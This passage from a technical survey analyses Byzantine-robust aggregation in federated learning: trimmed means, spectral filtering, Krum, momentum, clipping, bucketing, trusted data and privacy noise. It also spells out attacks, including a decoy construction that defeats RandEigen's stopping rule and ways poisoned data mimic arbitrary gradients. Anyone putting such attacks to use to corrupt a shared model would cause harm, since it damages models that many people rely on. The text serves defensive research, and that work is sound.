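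The trimmed mean has a better guarantee than RandEigen in any realistic system. With 5% Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean's worst-case bias is 0.24 times the total noise. RandEigen's bound would be smaller only if the clean vectors had an effective dimension above 600,000. Since a sample of n vectors has an effective dimension of at most n − 1, the server would need more than 600,000 workers.

The guarantee also covers only the average over RandEigen's random choices, so the error in a single round could be much larger. The proof links the short vectors to the full ones by bounding how much the projection can change a vector's removal probability. For a million parameters, the bound allows up to a 36% chance that this probability changes by more than 0.11. Actual projections are probably much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

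The stopping rule has a more serious problem. An attacker can make the largest variance stay the same in a particular round even while the bias is large. The proof concludes that the bias must be small once this variance stops falling, but it shows only that the variance falls in expectation while the bias is large.

Suppose 100 workers, eight of them Byzantine, face the exact version of the algorithm, which omits the random projection and power iteration. Measured in honest standard deviations, the attacker sends:

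- two decoys at +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 along one direction;
- two decoys at about +990,000 and −990,000 along a second, perpendicular direction;
- four identical vectors at 500,000 along a third.

In the first round, the largest variance is 2 × 10¹⁰, along the first pair of decoys. The algorithm removes that pair and almost certainly nothing else, because every other vector is close to the average along that direction. The largest variance now lies along the second pair. The attacker can place this pair slightly closer to the average, so that the variance is again 2 × 10¹⁰ when the server divides by 98 instead of 100. Because the variance has not changed, the algorithm stops removing vectors and averages the remaining 98. The second pair cancels out, but the other four false vectors move the average by about 20,000 standard deviations.

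An attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by multiplying all the false vectors by a constant, so the theorem fails for the exact version. The attack is harder against RandEigen because the random projection changes each decoy's squared length by about 4% at random, so the attacker can no longer match the two variances precisely. But Lee and colleagues derive RandEigen's guarantee from the theorem for the exact version, so that guarantee is unproved.

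The flaw looks fixable. A server could first discard extremely distant vectors, which would limit the damage. It could also keep filtering when the decline pauses and return the average with the smallest variance, as CAF does.

### Faster distance tests leave the same room

*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies random projection to Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median. The server projects each gradient down to 4,096 numbers, runs the aggregation rule on the projected vectors to get one weight per worker, and uses these weights to average the full gradients. With 50 workers on CIFAR-10, Krum's running time fell from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

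Projection makes these rules faster but not more robust. The size of the shift an attacker can make depends on the total noise σ, which a good projection preserves. In the running example, projecting to 4,096 dimensions raises the noise in each coordinate from 0.001 to about 0.0156. The permitted shift falls from 1,000 to √4,096 = 64 per-coordinate standard deviations, but its length is still 1. RandEigen also uses projection only for speed, and its robustness comes from the spectral filter.

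Projection weakens the proved bound. Zuo and colleagues show that it multiplies the Byzantine part of the error by up to (1 + e)/(1 − e), where e is the largest relative change in any squared length. With 50 workers and k = 4,096, their theorem guarantees only that e is at most about 0.5, so the bound roughly triples, although they call the acceleration almost free. Limiting the increase to 10% would require k of about 480,000. Typical distances change by only a few percent, so the real loss is probably small.

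The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. On the TinyImageNet photographs, inner-product manipulation stopped Krum from converging when 10% of workers were malicious, and stopped Bulyan and the geometric median at 30%, both with and without projection. In the other tests, projection usually changed accuracy by a few points in either direction, although Bulyan lost about 7 points in one CIFAR-100 test and Krum gained 10 in one CIFAR-10 test.

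The projected version of Bulyan assigns a single weight to each worker's entire gradient, so it can no longer discard one extreme value and keep the rest, as Bulyan's second stage normally does. Zuo and colleagues exclude the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean from their method for a similar reason, since projection mixes the coordinates together. They did not test the single-coordinate attack that Bulyan was designed to stop, so their tests could not show the full effect of this loss.

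## What other defences shrink the attacker's room?

Under every rule discussed so far, the attacker's room is proportional to the noise in the honest vectors, so reducing that noise shrinks the room. The server can also mix the vectors before aggregating them, restrict updates to fewer directions, or check updates against data that no worker controls.

### Larger batches and worker momentum

If each worker in the running example used batches 100 times as large, the total noise would fall from 1 to 0.1, the length of the true gradient. The largest shift that passes a distance test would also fall to 0.1, just enough to cancel the gradient. But each round would take 100 times as much computation. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) studies this trade-off for a fixed total number of gradient computations, so larger batches mean fewer updates. The best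 batch size grows with the Byzantine fraction, both in theory and in experiments with up to three Byzantine workers out of eight. Averaging over many honest workers already removes most of their noise, but the noise in each worker's gradient can still hide an attacker's shift.

Momentum reduces the noise without extra computation. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients,

m_new = β·m_old + (1 − β)·gᵢ,

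and sends this vector instead of the gradient. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, so the total noise settles at √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times σ. The table shows the effect in the running example if the true gradient barely changes over those rounds. The last two columns use the earlier biases for Gaussian noise, 0.32σ for the median and 1.28σ for Krum.

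| β | Rounds averaged | Noise in one worker's vector | Bias of the median | Bias of Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The true gradient has length 0.1, so with β = 0.99 even Krum's output would point downhill.

Momentum does not average out a steady shift. If the attacker adds the same shift of length 0.5 in every round and workers send plain gradients, the false vectors look more typical than honest ones. If workers send momentum with β = 0.99 instead, the honest vectors are only 0.1 apart and the false ones lie 0.5 away from them. The attacker can send any vector, so it will reduce its shift to avoid standing out, and momentum protects the model by forcing that reduction.

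### Why the server needs a memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a defence must use some history. The theorem covers every algorithm whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' identities separately in each round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan when workers send fresh gradients. For each such algorithm, there is a loss with curvature μ on which the final excess loss is at least of order εσ²/μ.

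A variant of the earlier example with zeros and ones shows why. In the first case, all 100 workers are honest and each sends 1 with a probability of 10% in every round, so the true gradient is 0.1. In the second, 80 honest workers always send 0, so the true gradient is 0, but the attacker has about ten of its 20 workers send 1, varying the number between rounds to imitate the randomness of the first case. The server receives the same mix of numbers in both cases, so if it ignores which worker sent which number, it cannot tell the cases apart even after many rounds.

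A server that tracks what each worker sends can easily tell the two cases apart. After 100 rounds, every worker in the first case has sent a one about ten times. In the second, 80 workers have never sent a one, and the other 20 have each done so about 50 times. Momentum builds this history into the vectors themselves, which cluster around 0.1 in the first case and around 0 and 0.5 in the second.

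The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for t rounds, so 20 of them are enough for only about 54 rounds if the logarithm is natural. It also proves only that an error remains, not the divergence described in the abstract.

With worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls at a rate of order

√( σ²·(1/n + ε) / T ).

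In the running example, 1/n + ε is 0.21, compared with 0.01 without an attacker. The bound therefore requires 21 times as many rounds, about as many as five honest workers would need alone. Adding workers hardly helps if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. The learning rate must also be small, because momentum includes gradients from earlier versions of the model.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules tested, especially against *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that momentum and robust aggregation worked best together, and either alone did poorly against some attacks.

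New work still builds on momentum. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), the server robustly aggregates momentum for Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the update of each weight matrix. The proof bounds the error in ordinary length, then converts the bound to a norm suited to matrices. For the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, this conversion can multiply the bound by up to the square root of the matrix's rank, so part of the dependence on dimension may return.

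The protection depends on the same workers being Byzantine throughout. If the attacker can control different workers each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Federated learning with millions of phones has a related problem, since a phone that takes part only once has no history to average.

Momentum also does not reduce heterogeneity, because differences between local datasets persist from round to round, just as an attack does. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* recalibrated *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation to the wider spread of honest gradients on heterogeneous data. The recalibrated attacks often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum.

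### Clipping

Norm clipping shortens every vector longer than some limit C to length C. This limits the effect of very long vectors, but in high dimension the harmful ones need not be long. In the running example, an honest gradient has length 1.005 and the false vector −9g has length 0.9, so any limit low enough to shorten the false vector also shortens the honest ones. With C = 0.5, the average of all 100 vectors changes from about −g to about −0.6g, which still points uphill.

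Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, report that fixed limits make training more robust against some attacks but are useless or even harmful against others. They propose a limit that adapts during training. A tighter limit is possible if the server measures length from a better starting point than zero. In centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced alongside momentum, the starting point v is the output of the previous round:

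F = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Centred clipping prevents any worker from moving the output by more than τ/n in one step. If τ equals the total noise σ, 20 Byzantine workers out of 100 can move the output by 0.2σ in one round. Part of that error carries over to the next round's starting point, so the bias settles at about 0.26σ, the same as for the geometric median. With momentum β = 0.99 and τ reduced to match, the bias would be about 0.018σ. Centred clipping takes about nd operations, and it did best in almost all of the CIFAR-10 tests.

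Its proved guarantee is much weaker. It covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, and at that share it allows a bias of 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that the server must know the noise level to set τ and must start with a good guess of the average.

An attacker can also exploit the starting point, because the server broadcasts it. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack that places false vectors relative to this point and adds a perturbation at right angles. This gets around centred clipping even when workers use momentum. Yang, Li and colleagues found in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) that newer rules based on clipping and filtering were also vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

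### Bucketing

When workers hold different local data, the server needs to average across workers instead of across rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes that the server put the vectors into random buckets of k, average each bucket, and apply a robust rule to the averages. The variance of the honest averages falls by a factor of k, but a single false vector contaminates its whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor.

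With 20% Byzantine workers, the bucket size k can be at most 2, since buckets of three could contaminate up to 60% of the averages. The theorem for Krum requires less than a quarter of the averages to be contaminated, which rules out even buckets of two, where up to 40% could be.

Bucketing can increase the median's bias when the noise is symmetric. In the running example, buckets of two reduce the noise from 1 to 0.71, but about 18 of the 50 averages contain a false vector. If those averages all lie on one side, the bias rises from 0.32 to about 0.55.

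Bucketing helps when honest vectors are skewed or form separate groups. If half the honest workers send −1 and half send 1, as in the earlier example, many buckets of two average to 0. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST when workers hold different digits. The first two columns have no attackers, and some digits are much rarer than others. In the last two, five of 25 workers are Byzantine and all copy the same honest worker, an attack called mimic.

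| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of two | Mimic | Mimic, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

In the mimic attack, every false vector is a copy of an honest worker's gradient, so no filter could reliably detect it from the vector's content. The copies give one worker's data six times its proper weight. Plain averaging performed at least as well against this attack as any robust rule, because it gives every worker the same small influence.

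### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues use a deterministic step instead of the random buckets. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages.

In the five-vector example, mixing replaces each vector with the average of itself and its three nearest neighbours. If the false vector is (12, −8), the three nearest neighbours of each honest vector are the other honest vectors, so all four honest vectors become (2, 2), the exact honest average. The false vector is averaged with every honest vector except (1, 3), the furthest from it, and becomes (4.75, −0.75). Because four of the five mixed vectors are identical, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return (2, 2).

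If the false vector is (0, 0), the honest vector (5, 4) is the outlier. The averages that replace (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 0) all exclude it and equal (0.75, 1), while the average that replaces (5, 4) excludes (0, 0) and equals (2, 2). All four rules now return (0.75, 1).

| Rule | Bias with (12, −8) | After mixing | Bias with (0, 0) | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.60 |
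| Trimmed mean | 0.94 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Geometric median | 1.09 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| Krum | 2.24 | 0 | 2.83 | 1.60 |

Mixing makes every rule behave like MultiKrum here. It helps Krum in both cases but hurts the other three when the false vector looks ordinary.

The same thing happens in the running example if the false vectors are identical and just pass the distance test. All 20 are then among the 80 nearest to every honest vector. The mixed vectors all move by a quarter of the shift, so any of the rules has a bias of about 0.25. Mixing therefore helps Krum a lot, the trimmed mean and the median less, and the geometric median hardly at all.

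The proved bound on the robustness coefficient κ after mixing is

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

With one Byzantine worker out of 100, this lowers the median's coefficient from 0.98 to at most 0.16. With 20 Byzantine workers, the bound is 2(κ + 1), where κ is the original coefficient. This bound is larger than κ, so it does not guarantee an improvement.

The advantage of mixing is clearer in experiments than in the bound. The next table adds bucketing and mixing to the earlier MNIST results with 17 workers, again under the worst of five attacks. All workers used momentum.

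| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Bucketing lowered the geometric median's accuracy under *A Little Is Enough* from 92% to 40%, probably because it raised the Byzantine share. Buckets of two turn 17 vectors into nine averages, and four Byzantine workers can contaminate four of them.

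Like Krum, mixing takes about n²d operations. It remains vulnerable to attacks that place malicious gradients within a dense group of honest ones, as STRIKE showed on ImageNet photographs.

### Fewer directions

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Divide-and-Conquer defence (DnC) reduces the computation needed for spectral filtering by looking for the direction of greatest variance in a random sample of the coordinates. The server can repeat this with other samples, and it averages the full vectors that pass the filter every time.

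Sampling coordinates weakens the filter only slightly when the attacker spreads its shift evenly across them. Sampling 10,000 of the million coordinates in the running example reduces the lengths of both the shift and the noise to a tenth. The attacker could then shift 20 false vectors by about 0.30 without exceeding the largest honest variance, compared with 0.28 against a filter that uses whole vectors.

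A shift in a single coordinate is harder to detect, because a 1% sample misses that coordinate 99% of the time. When it does, the false vectors equal the honest average in the sampled coordinates, so they receive the lowest scores and the server removes honest vectors instead. Even 100 independent samples would all miss the attacked coordinate 37% of the time. The server would need a separate limit on vector length to bound the shift.

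Other defences restrict the update itself. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists several that make updates sparse, so that most coordinates are zero. Keeping 10,000 coordinates in the running example would reduce the noise from 1 to 0.1. But if the true gradient is spread evenly across coordinates, its length also falls, from 0.1 to 0.01. The attacker can put its whole shift into the remaining coordinates, so its room is still ten times the gradient's length.

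Sparsity helps only if the retained coordinates hold more than their share of the gradient. If they held 90% of its squared length, the remaining gradient would be 0.095 long, about the same as the noise. The server must also choose the coordinates safely. If it keeps the largest entries of the aggregated update, an attacker can influence the choice by enlarging the entries it prefers.

Low-rank updates, which confine training to a subspace of r dimensions, have the same advantage and the same weakness. When r is smaller than the number of workers, they also give a spectral filter enough data. With r = 10, the largest variance among 80 honest gradients is about 1.8 times the true value, compared with about 13,000 times in a million dimensions. The attacker can still use the ten directions, and the model cannot learn anything that requires the others.

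Sparse messages can increase the attacker's room if workers use them only to save bandwidth. If each worker sends a different random 1% of its coordinates, multiplied by 100 to be correct on average, the squared length of each message is about 100 times that of the full gradient, and the total noise rises from 1 to about 10. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues note in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that naively combining compression with robust aggregation can severely weaken resilience. Recent methods, including the one in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026), use momentum to counter the added noise.

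### Trusted data

A server with some clean data can compute its own gradient g₀. In FLTrust, proposed by Cao, Fang and colleagues in 2020, the server gives each worker a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the worker's vector and g₀, or zero if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. It then rescales all the vectors to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. A reversed gradient gets no weight, so the method can work even when most workers are Byzantine.

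But the score measures agreement along only one direction out of a million. Suppose the server in the running example has as much clean data as one worker uses per batch. Honest gradients then have a cosine of about 0.01 with g₀, because both are mostly noise. An attacker who knows g can send a vector whose component along g is a tenth of its length, with the rest in a fixed direction at right angles to g. Its cosine with g₀ is also about 0.01, so it gets the same weight as an honest gradient. Twenty such vectors push the model about 0.2 in that fixed direction each round, twice the length of the true gradient.

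Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, criticise two other methods that use trusted data. One keeps the vectors nearest to g₀, and the other, Zeno, rewards a large inner product with g₀ and penalises length. With N trusted examples, both have an error of order √(d/N), so they do little better than training on the trusted data alone.

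The later version of this paper, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses the trusted gradient only where the workers disagree most:

1. Find the p directions in which the received vectors vary most.
2. If the variance exceeds a threshold in all p directions, randomly remove vectors, with a higher probability for those far out in these directions, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, output P·g₀ + (I − P)·a, where a is the average of the remaining vectors and P projects onto the p directions.

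If only a fraction α of the workers are honest, the attacker can create about 1/α groups of vectors that look equally credible. The centres of these groups can differ in only about 1/α directions, so a few components of the trusted gradient g₀ are enough to choose between them. The theorem requires the number of components, p, to be greater than 8/α. With 80% honest workers and p = 11, g₀ would contribute noise of 0.0033 instead of 1 in the running example.

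This "semi-verified" method works for any Byzantine fraction below one, and its error has no factor of √d, but only with at least on the order of d/α workers, which is more than a million in the running example. With 100 workers, the theorem requires a variance threshold of 0.8 and allows a bias of about 2.7, which is worse than using g₀ alone.

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested the method with 50 trusted examples and 500 workers, of which 20% or 80% were Byzantine. In linear regression with 80% Byzantine workers, it did about as well as the older methods when the model had 20 parameters, and better when it had 50 or 100. It also generally did better on MNIST with a network of about 25,000 parameters, far more than the theory allows for 500 workers. However, the attackers sent only random vectors or reversed gradients, and neither attack targets this method.

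The trusted data must also be kept secret from the attacker. Otherwise, as Zhao and Wan explain, the attacker can replace half of the vectors with mirror images of honest ones, reflected through the trusted average. The two groups are then equally far from that average, so the server cannot use the trusted data to tell which is real. Keeping the data secret may be hard during training, since each update the server broadcasts contains part of g₀.

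Another outside check is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a worker show that its input data are valid without revealing them. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) recommends such proofs because they would limit an attacker to poisoning its training data. The paper shows that sending arbitrary vectors can harm a model's performance on new data more than the best poisoning attack.

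### What robustness costs without an attack

A robust rule must discount unusual vectors even when they are honest. In the earlier example of 80 zeros and 20 ones, a server that tolerates 20 Byzantine workers with a finite robustness coefficient has to output 0. If all 100 workers are honest, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so its output is off by half a standard deviation.

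Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that this worst-case error grows with the number of Byzantine workers a rule tolerates. Chen, Zhang and Huang extend the result to any actual number f and assumed number f̂. If f̂ is at least f, the robustness coefficient cannot be below

f̂ / (n − f − f̂),

and some rule comes within a constant factor of this. If f̂ is too small, there may be no limit on the error at all. A trimmed mean that drops 19 values from each end, for example, keeps one of 20 enormous values, which can move the average anywhere.

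They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, where any attackers sent only random noise.

| Assumed f̂ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

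Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined the model. Guessing high is therefore safer, although overestimating by three lowered accuracy by about two points when workers had similar data and by 11 points when their data were very uneven. With f̂ = 4 and very uneven data, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because the random values took up many of the extreme positions, so the server discarded fewer honest values.

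The loss of accuracy falls mainly on workers with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with no attackers and one example per batch. Under Krum and both kinds of median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits, because the models never learned the other eight. Larger batches solve this when all workers draw from the same data, but not when each holds different digits.

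As in the earlier example of the 100 hospitals, no rule can fully solve the problem. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can still converge if the honest gradients come to agree as training progresses, which can happen in a model large enough to fit everyone's data. But with 20% Byzantine workers, the theorem requires the honest gradients to differ from their average by less than about 30% of that average's length, even with a very good aggregation rule.

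Robust aggregation may perform worse than plain averaging against a weak attacker. In label poisoning, malicious workers change the labels of their training examples but otherwise follow the protocol. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* shows that robust rules are too conservative for this attack and that the plain average can do better when workers hold different data. If zero-knowledge proofs did limit attackers to poisoning their data, the server might therefore do better without a robust rule.

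## How much does this matter in real training?

Researchers who accept the same theorems disagree about how much danger those theorems imply. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that very large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, conclude that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with defences that require little computation.

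### The case that large models cannot be secured

The pessimistic argument starts with large models' training data, which is written by billions of people and mostly unverified. These people have different opinions and would, for example, complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player differently. Each person also supplies far fewer examples than the model has parameters, so gradients would differ even between users who agreed about everything. Fake users are also easy to create, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

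Their main theorem on poisoning says that if honest vectors can have any length up to Δ, no rule can guarantee an error below

Δ · f/(n − f).

The proof adapts the earlier example of 80 zeros and 20 ones, putting f vectors in the smaller group and separating the two groups by a distance of 2Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues then set Δ to √d. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error cannot be guaranteed to stay below about a million.

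That figure depends a lot on the unit. With Δ = √d, the vectors have length one million, so the unavoidable error of 1,000 is 0.1% of their length. It would still be 0.1% in a model with ten parameters. The proof also requires one in a thousand honest users to have vectors two million away from everyone else's, all in the same direction. If users' vectors varied equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the best possible error with unlimited users would be about √0.001, or 0.03. With a billion users, the earlier formula for spectral filtering gives an error of about 1, ignoring constants.

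Real differences probably lie between these extremes. The gradients of people who write in a minority language differ from everyone else's in a shared direction, like those of the hospitals with unusual patients in the earlier example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call heterogeneity the bottleneck. They accept that training can be secure if honest users are in the majority and each supplies enough data from the same distribution.

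### The case that simple defences suffice

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could control far fewer workers than the 20% or more that papers on attacks commonly assume. For a phone keyboard with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for an attacker who sends arbitrary updates, because this requires breaking into each phone's software and staying hidden from malware scanners. Their limit is 0.1% for an attacker who only corrupts the data on the phones.

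These limits come from surveys and discussions with practitioners, not from a count of real attacks. They also don't rule out a rich attacker. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before engineering costs.

The experiments simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, and the server drew 25 to 50 of them per round. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging, with no defence.

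| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's figures in the first row conflict with a later section, which gives losses of about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 for arbitrary updates. The last column is also less reassuring than it looks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached during training. They acknowledge that under plain averaging a single arbitrary update stops all further learning. But if 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, the first malicious client is drawn after about 200 rounds on average, and the model can do well until then.

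The results for robust rules are stronger. MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and a simple limit on the length of each update all kept the loss of accuracy to about one point at these percentages. In a longer test, the attacker controlled 0.1% of clients and sent arbitrary updates for 5,000 rounds. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less than 5 points with the length limit. At 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, the length limit did better than the trimmed mean, although it has no comparable guarantee.

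The running example helps explain why such small percentages matter so little. If 0.1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 50 workers per round, about one round in 20 includes a malicious worker, usually just one. One false vector among 50 moves the coordinate-wise median by about 0.026 times the total noise, compared with 0.32 times when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. The shift still includes the factor of √d, but averaged over all rounds it is only about 0.0013 times the total noise, or roughly 1% of the true gradient's length. For the average shift to match the gradient, the noise would have to be about 800 times as long as the gradient, instead of ten times as in the example.

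This reasoning fails if the attacker can register fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that providers already prevent this, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before deploying federated learning. In a group of up to about 100 banks or hospitals, one compromised member is at least 1% of the workers and takes part in every round. For these groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professional security to keep attackers out, which may be reasonable but is unrelated to aggregation.

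Both papers consider an attacker share of 0.1%. They reach different conclusions mostly because El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask for a guarantee that covers the worst possible honest data, while Shejwalkar and colleagues measure accuracy under known attacks on three small datasets. The experiments cover only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so they don't test whether an attacker could teach a model to repeat propaganda while otherwise working well.

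### How concentrated is gradient noise?

Whether √d exaggerates the danger depends partly on the effective dimension, which has rarely been measured for large models. The closest figures come from *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), which estimates how many directions hold 95% of the variance of certain gradients in language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The estimates are about 96 directions for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen3-14B and 107 for DeepSeek-R1-14B.

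Such counts also put an upper bound on the effective dimension. In Mistral-7B, the top 64 directions hold 90.9% of the variance, so the largest of these must hold at least 0.909/64 of the total. The effective dimension is therefore at most 64/0.909, or about 70. The same calculation gives at most 72 and 74 for the other two models.

We can't infer from these measurements that a training server faces an effective dimension of 70. The gradients were apparently taken with respect to a model's hidden states (its internal activations), which have a few thousand coordinates, whereas a server aggregates gradients with respect to the parameters. Each estimate for the larger models also used only 200 text samples, which can vary in at most 200 directions, and the paper warns against treating the values as stable properties of the models.

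*Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) makes the related argument that a low effective rank suggests the useful part of the gradient lies in a small subspace. If so, projecting onto that subspace would remove some of the noise an attacker can hide in. But a low-dimensional signal doesn't imply that the noise is also low-dimensional.

If parameter gradients did have an effective dimension of 70, a distance test would allow an error about √70, or 8, times the noise in the noisiest direction. With equal noise in all seven billion directions, the factor would be about 84,000. So √d could greatly overstate how much better an ideal rule would do than a simple one. But the permitted shift would be just as long, as in the earlier example with unequal noise, because it depends only on the total noise σ.

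The ratio of σ to the gradient's length is therefore at least as useful as the effective dimension for predicting damage, and it is much easier to measure. The squared distance between two honest gradients from the same data averages 2σ², so an organisation could estimate σ from a trial run on its own machines.

### Privacy noise

The noise that workers add for local differential privacy can give an attacker far more room than in the earlier example. This noise must be large enough to hide whether any particular training example was in a worker's batch. If its standard deviation is τ in each of the d coordinates, its length is about τ√d.

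In the running example, suppose each worker averages 100 examples. The total noise in the average is 1, so the gradient of a single example has a length of about 10. Removing one example changes the average by about 10/100 = 0.1. To hide this change, the worker might add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is not a particularly strict level of privacy. Over a million coordinates, that noise has length

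0.1 · √1,000,000 = 100.

The added noise is 100 times as long as the sampling noise and 1,000 times as long as the true gradient. It raises the shift that passes a distance test from 1 to 100, and the median's bias from 0.32 to about 32. Even without an attacker, the average of 80 honest gradients would differ from the true gradient by 11.

In general, privacy noise of this kind has √(d/b) times the norm of the sampling noise, where b is the batch size. The worker has to hide the whole gradient of one example, which may point in any direction, so it must add noise in every direction, including those in which honest gradients barely vary.

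Larger batches help more than usual, because the privacy noise shrinks like 1/b and the sampling noise only like 1/√b. With batches of 100,000 examples, the privacy noise has length 0.1, the same as the true gradient. Training fewer parameters also helps. With 10,000 trainable parameters and batches of 100, the privacy noise would have length 10 instead of 100, assuming the gradient of one example stayed the same length.

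A trusted server could instead add noise once, after aggregation. This does not widen the attacker's room, but it still costs accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a lower bound on the mean squared error of any method that hides a whole user's contribution. Apart from logarithms and a factor for the strictness of the privacy, it is

d·Δ²/n².

El-Mhamdi and colleagues again take Δ to be √d and conclude that users must far outnumber parameters. But measured relative to the length of the vectors, the error is √d/n, which is only 0.001 for a trillion parameters and a billion users. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle for small groups of users, but it doesn't show that private training of large models is impossible. Their stronger argument is that some celebrated results on private language models protect only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining dataset.

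### Attackers who can only corrupt data

Many attackers can post text on the internet or mislabel photographs on their own phones, but cannot replace the gradients a worker sends. Any poisoned dataset has an equivalent gradient attack, since an attacker who controls a worker could compute the gradients of the poisoned data and send those. For some models, but not all, any gradient attack also has an equivalent poisoned dataset.

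It holds for linear regression, which predicts a number y from features x as θᵀx. The gradient of half the squared error is

(θᵀx − y)·x.

To make the gradient equal some vector v, the attacker can choose x = v and y = θᵀv − 1. Then θᵀx − y is 1, so the gradient is v. Hoang (2024) points out in *The poison of dimensionality* that one example can produce any gradient, provided the attacker knows θ and nothing restricts the features and labels.

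Hoang makes the same claim for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label, but the claim isn't quite true there. The inner product of any single example's gradient with the current parameters is at least about −0.28. A single example therefore can't strongly increase the model's confidence in its existing predictions, because the loss is nearly flat on examples it already classifies confidently. Even so, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, in personalised training with linear or logistic regression, every gradient attack can be matched by a poisoned dataset that does about as much harm.

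For neural networks, Shejwalkar and colleagues give a simple reason why data poisoning is weaker. Many networks contain the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can produce a slope of 500 there, but a worker that sends its own gradient can include any number.

#### Steering a linear model with poisoned data

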